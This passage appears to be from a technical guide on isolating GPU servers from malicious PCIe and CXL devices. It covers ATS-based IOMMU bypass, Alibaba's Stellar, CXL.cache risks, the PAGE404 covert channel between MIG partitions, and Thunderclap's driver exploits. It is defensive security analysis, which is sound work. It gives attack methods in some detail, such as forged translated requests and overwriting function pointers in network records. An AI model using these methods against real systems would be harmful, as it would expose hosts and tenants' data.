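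When several tenants share a server, turning ACS off would remove the isolation between them and, judging by Yan's results, wouldn't make their virtual machines faster. ATS restores the speed, but a card can bypass the IOMMU by falsely marking its requests as translated. An owner who won't accept that risk has to use the slower route. ACS doesn't affect NVLink, so on B200 servers the host's owner also has to set up partitions in Fabric Manager, a separate NVIDIA program, to prevent GPUs in different partitions from exchanging NVLink traffic.

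If the owner doesn't trust the card's firmware, the isolation settings help only when the IOMMU is in translated mode. The card can then reach the GPU buffers that programs have registered, but not the rest of the GPU's memory. If a program registers 2 GB of an 80 GB GPU's memory for network transfers and keeps the weights in the rest, a compromised card could read or alter only those 2 GB. If the program registers the weights themselves, for example to copy them to other servers, the IOMMU will let the card read them.

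The location of the switch also matters. On Grace Blackwell, the bridges that apply the ACS settings belong to NVIDIA's ConnectX and BlueField family, so malicious card firmware might be able to ignore the settings. An owner worried about this should choose a server that puts the network card and the GPU under different root ports, because the card's requests then have to pass through the CPU, whatever the card's firmware does.

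## Deciding which devices may translate their own addresses

Address Translation Services (ATS) restores the direct route between a virtual machine's network card and a GPU. But an owner who allows ATS for a device normally has to trust that device's firmware with all of host memory.

### One read with ATS

Suppose the network card at 17:00.0 has to read the 512-byte buffer from the first example, at IOVA 0x80806045C8.

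1. When Linux sets up the card, it turns on an enable bit in the card's registers and allows ATS in the IOMMU's entry for the card.
2. The card sends a translation request for the page at 0x8080604000. A two-bit field in the header contains 01, which means that the card wants an address and not data.
3. The IOMMU walks the page tables and returns the physical page, 0x1A2B3CD000, along with the card's permissions for it.
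4. The card stores the answer in its address translation cache (ATC), which Intel calls a device TLB.
5. The card sends a read request for 0x1A2B3CD5C8. The field now contains 10, which means "already translated", so the IOMMU lets the request through without looking at the page tables.
6. When the driver unmaps the buffer, the kernel has the IOMMU send the card an invalidation. The card deletes the translation and confirms that it has done so.

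An ordinary request has 00 in the field. Once the card has the translation, further reads from the same page need only the fifth step, which saves time and leaves more room in the shared IOTLB for other devices.

The IOMMU doesn't check whether the address in the fifth step is one it returned in the third. Malicious firmware could therefore put any physical address in a request and mark the request as translated. Strict mode doesn't help, because the request never goes through the page tables. The card also enforces its own read and write permissions, and it could confirm that it had deleted a translation but still keep it.

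A customer who controls only the card's driver can't normally forge such requests, because the card itself fills in the field. The customer would need a flaw in the card or a way to replace its firmware. FPGA cards are riskier if the customer's own circuits can set the field.

### The attack on Linux

Researchers suggested in 2010 that ATS might allow a device to bypass the IOMMU, and Markettos and colleagues demonstrated this in *Thunderclap*. Their fake network card could not reach any memory at first. They then changed its configuration data to advertise ATS, and Linux turned the feature on without further checks. When the card marked its requests as translated, it could read and write all memory.

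Only two of the researchers' nine test machines supported ATS: a server with an Intel Xeon E5-2670 and a Dell XPS 15 laptop. FreeBSD and macOS didn't support the feature, and the researchers suspected that Windows didn't either, so the attack applied only to Linux. Neither machine resembles a current GPU server, but the attack used ATS as its designers intended, so it should work on any server that accepts translated requests without checking their addresses.

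Intel responded with a Linux change that turned ATS off for Thunderbolt devices. Tiemann and colleagues repeated the warning in 2023 without a new experiment, and attributed all known IOMMU bypasses to misconfiguration or software flaws. But operators of GPU clouds now turn ATS on deliberately.

### Which controls a malicious card can ignore

An administrator can turn off ATS in several places, but malicious firmware can ignore the settings on the card itself.

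| Control | Where it takes effect | Does it stop malicious firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| ATS option in the card's firmware settings | the card | no |
| ATS enable bit | the card's registers | no |
| ATS permission in the IOMMU's entry for the device | the IOMMU | yes, for requests that reach the IOMMU |
| ACS translation blocking | the port above the device | yes, for all translated requests, if the port isn't part of the card |

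The IOMMU's setting protects host memory, but not a neighbouring GPU if the switch's direct translated setting is on. Translation blocking stops translated requests at the first port.

Linux does not enable ATS for untrusted devices, but it treats every device in an internal slot as trusted. A drive that never supported ATS could start to advertise it after a malicious firmware update, and Linux might enable it at the next restart.

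This rule also had a gap for virtual functions, because Linux checked the trust status of the virtual function but not that of the physical card. In June, Shrivastava (2026, *PCI/ATS*) proposed a patch that checks both. According to Shrivastava (2026, *iommu*), the same series corrects cases where Linux fails to turn on ATS under heavy load but the IOMMU driver's records don't show the failure.

The boot parameter `pci=noats` turns off ATS for the whole server and makes Linux turn on translation blocking on every port that supports it. This is the simplest choice for a server that doesn't need ATS.

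### Processors that check translated requests again

When a device sends a translated request, Intel and AMD IOMMUs have traditionally checked only whether the device may use ATS, not which address it sends. Some newer processors also check the address, but each design protects only certain memory.

In 2021, AMD introduced SEV-SNP, a feature for confidential virtual machines. EPYC processors with SEV-SNP keep a table that records the owner of each physical page. The IOMMU checks this table even for translated requests, so a device shouldn't be able to write to a confidential virtual machine's private pages. The table doesn't protect the host's kernel from the device.

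In split-stage ATS, an optional mode of Arm's SMMUv3 design, the SMMU gives the device only a guest address and translates it with the hypervisor's tables when a request arrives. A forged request can reach only the memory of the device's own virtual machine. But a switch can't match a guest address to a GPU, so this mode prevents the direct routing that AI clouds want ATS for. Arm's extension for confidential virtual machines adds a device permission table, which the SMMU can use to check the physical page of each translated request.

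Arm licenses these designs to many manufacturers, and the features are optional. An owner can rely on one only if the processor includes it and the hypervisor turns it on.

### Why AI clouds allow ATS

ATS lets traffic between a virtual machine's GPU and network card avoid the detour that ACS imposes. In H100 tests presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference, this raised throughput from 85 to 390 Gb/s.

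VMware's *Deploy Distributed LLM Inference with GPUDirect RDMA over InfiniBand* requires both features. The guide describes two Dell servers, each with eight H100 GPUs and eight ConnectX-7 cards, that together run models too large for one server. It says that ACS without ATS can cut the available bandwidth by half or more. VMware's hypervisor, ESX, turns on ACS and ATS by default, and version 9 also turns on the direct translated setting. The administrator still has to check that ATS is on in each network card. The guide warns that outdated switch firmware or wrong ACS and ATS settings can crash the host. It doesn't mention that ATS lets a card's firmware bypass the IOMMU.

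IBM had the same reason for allowing ATS on its training cluster. In *Vela*, Mohan, Walkup and colleagues (2025) describe ATS as a "workaround" for the security requirement that ACS imposes. In a test with 32 A100 GPUs, a standard operation that combines data from all GPUs reached up to 97 GB/s with GPUDirect RDMA, but no more than 16 GB/s when the data passed through host memory. The gap was partly due to the servers' slow PCIe 3.0 links between the CPUs and the switches. With ATS and other tuning, virtual machines trained models within about 5% of bare-metal speed.

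### Stellar's chain of addresses

Alibaba first used ATS in the same way, but later built a network card that avoids most of the lookups. Lu and colleagues describe the system, called Stellar, which had run in Alibaba's cloud for more than a year by 2025. Because customers' containers run inside small virtual machines, an address goes through several translations.

Suppose a program in a container registers two buffers, one in main memory and one in GPU memory. In the paper's simplified example, the buffers have these addresses:

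| Buffer | Address the program uses | Guest's physical address | Real physical address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 0xD4 | 0xA8 | 0x20 |
| GPU memory | 0xFB | 0xE0 | 0x00 |

The driver in the container has only the first two addresses. It writes them into the network card's memory translation table, which handles the first step of the translation. In Alibaba's older system, the card used Address Translation Services (ATS) to get the real address and kept it in its Address Translation Cache (ATC).

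This chain breaks if the host moves a page, because the guest's address then leads to the wrong memory. The older system therefore pinned a container's memory in advance, which took 390 seconds for 1.6 TB. Stellar pins and maps each 2 MB block only when a program first uses it for DMA. In a test with 1.6 TB, this cut start-up time from 305 to 20 seconds. It should also improve security, because the IOMMU has no mappings for blocks that haven't been used for DMA.

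But the large blocks caused a serious bug. One block contained both a GPU's command queue and the address of a register on the network card. When the network program ended, the block stayed mapped because the GPU was still using it. The guest then reused the register's address for a new command queue, but the IOMMU still sent the GPU's reads to the network card. The GPU received invalid commands and failed. Alibaba fixed the bug by moving the register to a separate address range.

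### How Stellar skips the lookup

According to Lu and colleagues, an ATC holds translations for only tens of thousands of pages. They tested a 200-gigabit ConnectX-6 with 16 connections and 4 KB pages, the worst case for the cache. Throughput fell from 190 to 170 Gb/s once messages exceeded 2 MB, and to about 150 Gb/s beyond 32 MB. At 32 MB, the 16 messages cover about 131,000 pages. Each ATC miss sent another translation request to the IOMMU, which added to the misses in the IOTLB.

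Stellar stores the real address of GPU memory in the card's much larger translation table, and also records whether each buffer is in a GPU or in main memory. The card then handles the two kinds differently:

- For a GPU buffer, it sends the real address and marks the request as translated. The switch passes the request straight to the GPU.
- For a buffer in main memory, it marks the request as untranslated. The switch sends the request up to the IOMMU, which translates it as usual.

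With this design, throughput stayed constant as messages grew. On Alibaba's own 400-gigabit card, GPUDirect RDMA reached 393 Gb/s, compared with 141 Gb/s for two earlier designs that sent the traffic through the CPU.

Stellar is also a working example of a card that marks requests as translated without first getting the address from the IOMMU. Alibaba's engineers use this for speed, but an attacker who controlled the card's firmware could use it to reach any address.

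### What Stellar's customers have to trust

Stellar's GPU traffic bypasses the IOMMU, so the protection of weights in GPU memory depends on the card's table and on the host driver that manages it. If the driver failed to remove an entry after a program released its buffer, the card could keep reading whatever the GPU stored there next.

Customers also depend on the card to isolate them from one another. In the older system, each container had its own virtual function with its own requester ID. One server model's PCIe switches could each register only 32 of these IDs for GPUDirect RDMA, too few for servers with more than 100 containers. Stellar's virtual devices all share the card's single requester ID, which removes the limit but means the IOMMU can't use the ID to apply separate rules to each customer.

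Stellar replaces those rules with checks in the card and its driver. Each virtual machine gets its own registers and its own protection domain. Protection domains are an RDMA feature that lets a connection use only memory registered in the same domain. A flaw in these checks could expose one customer's model weights to another, and the IOMMU might not block the improper request. With separate virtual functions, the IOMMU could still limit the damage from some of these flaws.

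Virtual functions with ATS are no safer than Stellar against fully malicious firmware, because the firmware could forge translated requests in either system. Alibaba designed the card, so it has more reason to trust the firmware than an owner who buys cards from someone else.

### The conflict with passthrough mode

On one of Alibaba's server models, ATS didn't work when the host used passthrough mode (`iommu=pt`). Lu and colleagues suspected the processor or the kernel but never found the cause. They switched the hosts to translated mode (`iommu=nopt`), which made ATS work but slowed the host's own TCP traffic.

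IBM had the same problem, and Mohan and colleagues, with NVIDIA's help, traced it to a bug in Linux that probably explains Alibaba's problem too. The bug involves the Smallest Translation Unit, the smallest block of memory a translation can cover. This setting belongs to the physical card, and all the card's virtual functions share it. Gunthorpe explains that Linux set it only when turning on ATS for the physical card, which it usually didn't do in passthrough mode. The virtual functions then couldn't use ATS either.

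Gunthorpe's August 2024 patch makes Linux set the value when it first detects the card. Linux has included the patch since version 6.12, so an owner no longer has to choose between passthrough on the host and ATS in the virtual machines.

An owner who switched to translated mode because of this bug has reason to be cautious about switching back, because translated mode also limits which memory the host's drives and management devices can access, as long as they can't use ATS. IBM saw no significant slowdown in GPU work or GPUDirect RDMA. Alibaba saw a significant slowdown in the host's TCP traffic, which IBM's comparison didn't cover.

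### When a device doesn't confirm an invalidation

With ATS, the kernel can't safely reuse a page until the device has deleted its translation for that page. If the device doesn't confirm the deletion, the kernel must either keep waiting or carry on after a timeout. Carrying on may leave the device with access to the page indefinitely, whereas Linux's lazy mode normally limits this leftover access to about 10 milliseconds.

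Healthy devices can cause such timeouts too, because PCIe permits a device to ignore invalidations during a reset. Hypervisors reset devices routinely, for example before giving them to a new customer. In June 2025, Chen, in *Disable ATS via iommu during PCI resets*, proposed that Linux handle each reset as follows:

1. It moves the device to a blocking domain, in which the IOMMU gives it no access to memory.
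2. The IOMMU driver turns off ATS, waits for earlier invalidations to finish and sends no new ones.
3. Linux resets the device.
4. It restores the device's previous translation tables and turns ATS back on if necessary.

Chen's seventh version, from November 2025, applied this to all of Linux's existing reset functions, and Bjorn Helgaas, the PCI maintainer, approved it. The change appears to have been in Linux by May 2026, when Chen, in *iommu*, described its reset function as existing code. Chen's follow-up series fixes several bugs in it, including one that could make the kernel use memory it had already freed. Rödel (2026) lists eight such fixes in an 11 May reply in *iommu*. Administrators should check that their distribution's kernel has the fixes as well as the original change.

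These patches cover only resets that software starts. A port can also cut off a device automatically after a serious error, and Linux is notified only afterwards. In the discussion of Chen's 2025 proposal, Gunthorpe called such events rare and treated handling them as a separate project. But Gunthorpe also insisted that an invalidation "cannot fail" and that if the device doesn't confirm it, the IOMMU must block the device's translated requests.

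Chen's *iommu/arm-smmu-v3* (2026) would make Linux on Arm servers turn off ATS for a device in the SMMU if an invalidation times out, and quarantine the device until a successful reset. The proposal was in its fourth version in May 2026. It would protect against a device that stops responding, but not against one that falsely confirms an invalidation.

Resets can also erase the switch settings that ATS depends on. At IBM, an NVIDIA tool that reset the GPUs also cleared registers in the PCIe switch without informing the hypervisor, and the host crashed when GPUDirect RDMA started. NVIDIA advised IBM to reset the GPUs through Linux instead. VMware's guide similarly replaces the default reset, which affects the bridge above the GPU, with one that affects only the GPU. Since a lost setting could weaken isolation without causing a crash, administrators should compare the switches' ACS settings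 before and after a reset.

### Choosing which devices may use ATS

The safest policy is to block translated requests everywhere and make exceptions for devices that need ATS.

| Device | ATS | Port above the device |
|---|---|---|
| Network card that a virtual machine uses for GPUDirect RDMA | on, if the owner trusts the firmware | translation blocking off, direct translated on |
| Network card on a bare-metal server | off | translation blocking on |
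| GPU | off, unless its software needs ATS, as CUDA does on Grace Hopper | translation blocking on if ATS is off |
| Drives, management controllers and hot-swap bays | off | translation blocking on |

A bare-metal server can use the direct route between GPU and network card without ATS, because the card already has the GPU's real address.

Linux has no simple switch that turns off ATS for a single trusted device. If a device advertises ATS and Linux turns it on, translation blocking will stop the device's normal requests, so the administrator should first turn off ATS in the device's firmware settings. For a drive that has never supported ATS, such a failure would be a useful warning that somebody may have changed the firmware.

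In `lspci` output, `ATSCtl: Enable+` means that ATS is on in the device, and `TransBlk+` in a port's ACS settings means that the port blocks translated requests. The port's setting is stronger evidence because the device reports its own ATS status, which malicious firmware could falsify.

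## Servers whose CPU and GPU share memory coherently

In some newer servers, the CPU and GPU can each cache the other's memory, and the hardware ensures that neither uses an outdated copy. This is called cache coherence. A GPU can copy a small block of host memory into its cache, change it there and send out the new contents only when another processor needs them. The CPU can also read and write GPU memory as if it were its own. But coherent requests use physical addresses, so the IOMMU usually checks a device's permission in advance and doesn't check the access itself.

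NVIDIA connects its Grace CPUs to its GPUs with a coherent link called NVLink-C2C. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) reports that the link carries up to 450 GB/s in each direction on Grace Hopper. At that rate, a compromised GPU could read 1 TB of host memory in about 2.2 seconds. Compute Express Link (CXL) is an open standard that offers similar coherent memory sharing over PCIe's physical connections.

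### One GPU access to CPU memory

Suppose a program on a Grace Hopper server loads weights into ordinary host memory, and the GPU reads them there without copying them first.

1. The GPU looks for the virtual address in its own translation caches.
2. If it finds nothing, it sends an ATS request over NVLink-C2C. The request includes a process number (PASID) that identifies the program.
3. The Grace CPU's SMMU looks up the address in a system-wide page table in CPU memory, which the CPU also uses. It checks whether the program may access the page and returns the physical address.
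4. The GPU stores the translation.
5. The GPU requests the data by physical address, in blocks of at most 128 bytes, and can keep a copy in its caches.

The permission check happens in the third step. *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* (2024) describes the SMMU's role and a second page table that only the GPU uses. *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) identifies a dedicated unit, the ATS-TBU, that speeds up the translations.

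Sharing the program's page table gives the GPU much wider access than mapping individual buffers. The GPU can get a translation for anything the program has in memory, including encryption keys that no GPU code uses. Compromised GPU firmware could also send the process number of another program that uses the same GPU. The SMMU would probably approve the request, because it can't verify which program the request is for.

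CPU accesses to GPU memory go through the CPU's own page tables, so the SMMU isn't involved. If GPU memory has ordinary physical addresses, a network card in passthrough mode may be able to reach both GPU memory and host memory.

### What NVIDIA documents about Grace

NVIDIA publishes a list of Linux build settings for Grace servers. Several affect memory protection:

| Setting | NVIDIA's advice | Effect |
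|---|---|---|
| `CONFIG_IOMMU_DEFAULT_PASSTHROUGH` | off (required) | devices use translation by default |
| `CONFIG_IOMMU_SVA` and `CONFIG_ARM_SMMU_V3_SVA` | on (required) | the GPU can use a program's page tables |
| `CONFIG_ARM64_64K_PAGES` | on (required with NVIDIA's GPU driver) | pages are 64 KB instead of 4 KB |
| `CONFIG_IOMMU_DEFAULT_DMA_LAZY` | on (recommended) | devices can briefly use old translations |
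| `CONFIG_INIT_ON_ALLOC_DEFAULT_ON` | off (recommended) | new pages may contain old data |

A 512-byte buffer shares a 64 KB page with 65,024 other bytes, compared with 3,584 on a 4 KB page. NVIDIA warns that its performance settings for Grace, which include not clearing new pages, "may affect system security".

NVIDIA began recommending lazy mode in August 2025, when it added the setting to its kernel guide (NVIDIA, 2023, last updated November 2026). An Ubuntu kernel for Google's cloud adopted lazy mode soon afterwards, according to *NVIDIA Grace update for Google (Sep 2025)* (2025). A Grace server may therefore use lazy mode even though Linux normally uses strict mode on Arm. This mainly affects network cards and drives, because lazy mode applies to buffers that kernel drivers map, not to page tables that the GPU shares with a program.

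Since August 2026, the guide has also required `CONFIG_ARM64_ERRATUM_4118414`, a workaround for a fault in the Grace processor. The workaround makes the kernel repeat the instruction that discards old address translations. NVIDIA doesn't explain in the guide whether the fault could leave the GPU with access to a page that a program has freed, so owners should treat the workaround as a security fix. The guide links to a tool that checks which of NVIDIA's recommended patches a kernel includes.

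### What NVIDIA leaves undocumented

NVIDIA's kernel guides for Grace don't specify whether the CPU checks the physical address in the fifth step, or whether Grace includes the optional features in Arm's SMMU design for doing so. One of the listed patches for virtual machines refers to ordinary ATS, in which the device receives the real physical address, so Linux probably doesn't use Arm's split-stage mode on these servers. Without a clear answer from NVIDIA, an owner should assume that a GPU with malicious firmware can read and write all of the CPU's memory.

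The studies above examined Grace Hopper, and there is less public analysis of Grace Blackwell. NVIDIA says that CUDA needs ATS and process numbers across the Grace platform, so Grace Blackwell servers probably translate addresses in much the same way.

Large Grace Blackwell systems also use NVLink to connect GPUs in different servers. Fatima, Ta and Beckmann (2026), in *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods*, explain that a memory request between these GPUs carries a network address, which the receiving GPU translates into a local one. The CPU's SMMU isn't involved. NVLink and the similar UALink standard both include a unit for this translation, but the researchers found little published detail about it, so they simulated a plausible design of their own. In the simulation, translation slowed small exchanges between GPUs by up to 1.4 times. They measured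 only speed, so their results don't show whether the real unit would block a request from a compromised GPU.

### The three protocols of CXL

CXL combines three protocols, and an IOMMU protects against misuse of only one of them in the usual way.

| Protocol | What it does | What checks each access |
|---|---|---|
| CXL.io | works like PCIe, including ordinary DMA | the IOMMU, unless the device marks the request as already translated |
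| CXL.cache | lets a device cache and change host memory | normally nothing after the initial translation |
| CXL.mem | lets the CPU use memory on the device | the CPU's own page tables |

*Cohet* (2025) describes three types of CXL device. Type 1 devices, such as some network cards, use CXL.io and CXL.cache. Type 2 devices, such as GPUs with their own memory, use CXL.io, CXL.cache and CXL.mem. Type 3 devices are memory expanders and use CXL.io and CXL.mem.

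CXL.mem creates a different risk from a DMA attack because the CPU sends data to the device. If the operating system puts weights on a memory expander, malicious firmware on the expander could read or alter them without sending a DMA request, so the IOMMU can't prevent it.

A type 2 device's memory also becomes part of the host's physical address space, as *A Novel Extensible Simulation Framework for CXL-Enabled Systems* (2024) explains. Other devices in passthrough mode may then be able to access it.

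### How a device borrows a block of host memory

Suppose a network card uses CXL.cache to update a counter in host memory.

1. The card sends an ATS request over CXL.io. The IOMMU checks its page tables and returns the physical address. The reply also indicates whether the card may use CXL.cache for that page or only CXL.io.
2. Over CXL.cache, the card asks the host for ownership of the 64-byte block that contains the counter.
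3. If another device has a copy of the block, the host tells that device to discard it.
4. The host grants ownership and the card receives the data.
5. The card changes the counter in its own cache. When another processor needs the block, the host asks for it and the card returns the new contents.

*An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* (2023) describes address translation as the access control that isolates virtual machines from one another. With ordinary DMA, the card can skip ATS and leave translation to the IOMMU, but it can't do this with CXL.cache. Gunthorpe explains that CXL.cache defines only requests with physical addresses, because the host uses those addresses to invalidate cached copies.

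### What a dishonest caching device could do

A malicious device could skip address translation and request a block at any physical address. If the host didn't check that address, the device could read or change any host memory, including data that exists only in the CPU's caches. It could also ignore the limits that came with a translation, for example by requesting ownership of a page it is only allowed to read.

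CXL.cache has an operation that lets a device push a block directly into the CPU's last-level cache. It is meant to return results quickly, but a device that forges the address could use it to replace data the CPU is about to use. A device could also withhold a block, which might make a CPU core wait until the server fails.

These attacks follow from the protocol's design, but nobody appears to have demonstrated one on real CXL hardware. The closest demonstration is *Thunderclap*, in which a fake PCIe card used ATS to reach all memory. CXL.cache similarly relies on the device following the protocol. *Formalising CXL Cache Coherence* (2024), which models the protocol mathematically, explicitly assumes that each device keeps its internal caches consistent, so proofs that rest on this assumption don't cover a device that violates it.

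AMD's page-ownership table and Arm's optional device permission table might stop a forged request, because they can reject translated PCIe requests for protected pages. A server's owner should ask the processor's manufacturer whether the same check covers CXL.cache, and whether it protects the host's kernel or only confidential virtual machines.

### Whether Linux should trust these devices automatically

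Linux already turns on ATS for a CXL.cache device if translation is on, according to Gunthorpe. In January 2026, Intel engineer Kevin Tian relayed his colleague Dan Williams's worry that Linux shouldn't do this blindly, because such a device can read data out of the CPU's caches. Williams wanted administrators to approve each device first. Later, a device could prove its identity with a certificate instead, or a more secure form of ATS might make approval unnecessary.

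Gunthorpe preferred to make such decisions before Linux loads a device's driver. Developers already planned to do this in confidential virtual machines, and other systems could reuse that plan. This would be a reasonable solution, but an ordinary GPU server won't benefit until its distribution adopts it.

A series of patches from NVIDIA addresses Arm servers, where passthrough mode turns ATS off and so breaks CUDA. Chen's *Allow ATS to be always on for certain ATS-capable devices* proposes keeping ATS on for CXL.cache devices and for a list of NVIDIA devices that behave similarly without using CXL. The sixth version, from May 2026, has the PCI maintainer's approval. It describes no new switch for administrators, but `pci=noats` still turns ATS off, and Linux still doesn't enable it for untrusted devices.

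The patches add little risk for a device in passthrough mode, because it can already reach all host memory. A more worrying, indirect effect is that Grace owners may switch to passthrough for speed once it no longer breaks CUDA, which would remove the limits on what memory their network cards and drives can reach. An owner who relies on translation should therefore set `iommu.passthrough=0` explicitly.

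The list of NVIDIA devices includes a "CX10 Family" with NVLink-C2C, probably future ConnectX-10 network cards. If these cards need ATS to work, their owners will no longer be able to turn ATS off and still use the card.

Gunthorpe also wanted Linux to turn on ATS for any device that declares support for CXL.cache, even if the device isn't using it yet, because a reset might activate the protocol later and the device would then fail without ATS. Gunthorpe argued that turning on ATS unnecessarily would reduce speed slightly at most. That is true if the device isn't malicious, but on a server in translated mode, turning on ATS for more devices also lets more firmware bypass the page tables.

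The developers agree that ATS should be off when Linux blocks a device completely, but Intel's driver currently leaves it on and relies on the IOMMU to reject the device's requests. Gunthorpe considered this secure enough, but Tian wanted Linux to turn ATS off explicitly.

### A demonstrated leak between customers on one GPU

In the clearest published attack on Grace Hopper, *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) showed that one customer can learn what another is doing on the same GPU without reading the other's memory. They used Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an NVIDIA feature that divides a GPU into partitions with separate memory and processing units.

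The attack exploits how Grace Hopper moves data from CPU memory to GPU memory. Hardware counters record how often the GPU accesses each 2 MB region of CPU memory. After 256 accesses to a region, NVIDIA's driver moves the most recently used 64 KB page into GPU memory. The paper reports that the GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and that all MIG partitions share them.

Two programs in different partitions can use the counters to communicate secretly. The receiver accesses one of its pages almost 256 times and then pauses. To send a 1, the sender accesses enough other pages to push the receiver's counter out of its set. To send a 0, it does nothing. The receiver then makes its last few accesses and checks whether its page has moved. This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors.

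Other customers' work delays the driver when it moves pages, so a spy can also learn about that work by timing the moves. In experiments, these timings were enough to identify, with about 90% accuracy or better, which language model a victim was running, and to estimate the length of its prompts with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They also revealed some information about programs that a victim ran only on the CPU.

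At 8,500 bits a second, sending 1 TB of weights would take about 30 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds. The sending program would already need to be able to read the key, so the channel only helps an attacker get a secret out.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't require a shared link. Their reply is convincing for the set-up they tested, in which two containers shared one GPU and one driver. They describe containers as the strongest separation available for MIG on Grace Hopper, although NVIDIA's virtualisation guide lists MIG as supported for virtual machines on Grace. An owner can avoid the problem by giving each GPU to only one customer at a time.

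### What to configure and what to ask the vendor

On a Grace server, the owner can set `iommu.strict=1` to override NVIDIA's lazy-mode recommendation and `init_on_alloc=1` to clear new pages. Both may slow some work, so the owner should measure the effect. Turning off ATS isn't practical, because CUDA needs it.

For a CXL device, the strongest control is to disable CXL.cache on the port, if the server's firmware allows this and the device can work without it. The link then can't carry CXL.cache requests, whatever the device's firmware does. Turning off ATS alone may not be enough, since a malicious device can guess a physical address without a translation.

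| Hardware | What the owner can control | What to ask the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| GPU on NVLink-C2C | SMMU mode, kernel fixes, which programs and customers share the GPU | Does the CPU check the physical addresses that the GPU sends? |
| CXL accelerator or network card | whether the port uses CXL.cache | Which checks apply to CXL.cache requests, and for which memory? |
| CXL memory expander | which programs store data on it | Does the CPU encrypt the data and detect changes to it? |
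| GPUs linked across servers | which servers share an NVLink network | What stops one GPU from reaching another's private memory? |

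## Hardening drivers against devices that stay inside permitted memory

Even a correctly configured IOMMU must let a device access the memory it shares with its driver. A network card must read its descriptors and write incoming packets, so an attacker who controls the card's firmware can write false values to the shared memory at any time. If the driver acts on a false value, the damage can extend beyond the shared memory, because the CPU running the driver can access all of memory.

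The shared memory may also hold data that the driver's developer didn't intend to share, because the IOMMU checks access by whole pages. Network drivers often use 2 KB buffers for incoming packets, so the kernel may keep its own data in the other half of a 4 KB page.

### A fake network card that works

With the IOMMU on, a malicious card needs a driver to map memory for it, and copying a real card's identity isn't enough to make the driver do so. When Markettos and colleagues copied a network card's identity on FreeBSD, the driver detected that the device didn't behave like a network card and stopped before mapping any buffers.

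Researchers built Thunderclap, an FPGA board with an Arm processor, to behave as a working network card. The processor ran the QEMU emulator's complete software model of the Intel 82574L, a common gigabit network card. The board turned the model's simulated memory accesses into real PCIe requests, and QEMU's networking code produced plausible traffic. The operating system loaded its normal driver, mapped buffers for the card and gave it packets to send.

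The card could then read and alter the pages that the driver had mapped. It could also tell what each buffer was for, because it followed the driver's descriptors. It had some control over timing too, since a driver normally keeps a buffer mapped until the card reports that it has finished.

According to the Thunderclap project's website, *Modern computers are vulnerable to malicious peripheral devices*, the board recommended for running its attacks costs $4,500, but altered firmware in a server's own devices could carry out the same attacks.

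### What the card could do on each operating system

Even Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1, which had a formal security certification, left the IOMMU off by default, so the researchers turned it on wherever the system could use it.

On macOS, all devices shared one set of page tables, so memory mapped for one device was open to every other. Network buffers stayed mapped from early in the boot process. In a test, a computer sent secret data over an encrypted VPN connection through its built-in network port, and the fake card was then plugged in. The card retrieved the data unencrypted, because macOS had decrypted it in memory that every device could read.

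The card also took control of the Mac. macOS describes network data in 256-byte records, 16 to a page, and some records contain a function pointer, the address of code that the kernel later runs to free the record. The card replaced this pointer and made the kernel open a terminal with administrator rights. macOS loads its kernel at a random position in memory at each start to make such attacks harder, but its own drivers had left a kernel address in pages that devices could read.

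FreeBSD gave each device its own page tables, so the fake card couldn't read other devices' buffers. But FreeBSD's network records had the same kind of function pointer, which the card could use to make the kernel run code of the attacker's choice.

Linux kept its main packet records on separate pages from the packet data, which blocked this attack, but a card could still reach other data that shared a page with its buffers. On a Fedora desktop, the driver took its 2 KB buffers from the kernel's general memory allocator, so the other half of a page could contain almost anything. In one case it held a table of functions that rewrite the addresses in packets. A card that changed this table might redirect the computer's traffic to an attacker.

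The fake card then stopped reporting that it had sent its packets, so Linux left their pages mapped while other parts of the kernel reused the remaining space on them. This let the card read unencrypted VPN traffic and messages between local programs. Strict mode doesn't prevent this, because the driver hasn't unmapped the buffer yet.

Windows 7, Windows 8.1 and the Home and Pro editions of Windows 10 didn't use the IOMMU at all, so a simple scanning card could read and change all memory. The researchers found with a debugger that Windows, too, kept function pointers in its network records, so turning on the IOMMU would not have been enough to protect it.

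### How the vendors responded

Markettos and colleagues began informing vendors in 2016. By 2019, the responses were as follows:

| System | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Version 10.12.4 scrambled the function pointers with a secret number and moved related settings out of devices' reach | Devices could still read all network traffic, and a card could still crash the kernel |
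| Windows | Windows 10 version 1803 turned on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt devices in new computers | Buffers could still share pages with other data, and older computers needed new firmware |
| Linux | Version 5.0 turned on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt devices and turned off ATS for them | Buffers could still share pages with other data |
| FreeBSD | The project said malicious devices were outside the threats its security team handles | All the flaws found |

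Some of these fixes proved weak. In *Characterizing, Exploiting, and Detecting DMA Code Injection Vulnerabilities*, Markuze, Vargaftik and colleagues (2021) point out that the scrambled field in macOS has only two possible values, so an attacker who has located the kernel can work out the secret number. Markuze and colleagues also report that, as far as they knew, the FreeBSD flaw was still there in October 2020.

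The Linux changes and the bounce buffers added later give a GPU server little protection, because Linux treats cards in the server's internal slots as trusted.

### Finding exposed data in Linux drivers

Markuze and colleagues set out to measure how common these exposures are in Linux. They distinguish four ways in which a device can get access to data beyond its buffer:

- The driver places the buffer inside a larger record of its own.
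- The kernel stores its own bookkeeping beside the buffer.
- Two buffers share a page, so the device can still reach the page through one buffer's address after the driver unmaps the other.
- The memory allocator happens to put unrelated data on the same page.

The paper's SPADE program searches driver source code for the first three. In Linux 5.0, it examined 1,019 calls that map a buffer and flagged 742 of them, or 73%, as potentially vulnerable. The abstract gives this figure as 72% of device drivers, but SPADE counted calls. To exploit a flagged call, the device must also find the exposed data and change it at the right moment.

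Most of the exposure came from the kernel's design rather than from careless drivers. Linux puts a small record called `skb_shared_info` at the end of each packet's data buffer, and 464 of the calls exposed this record, which can lead the kernel to a function pointer. Markettos and colleagues had found that Linux keeps its main packet records away from devices, but the separation is incomplete.

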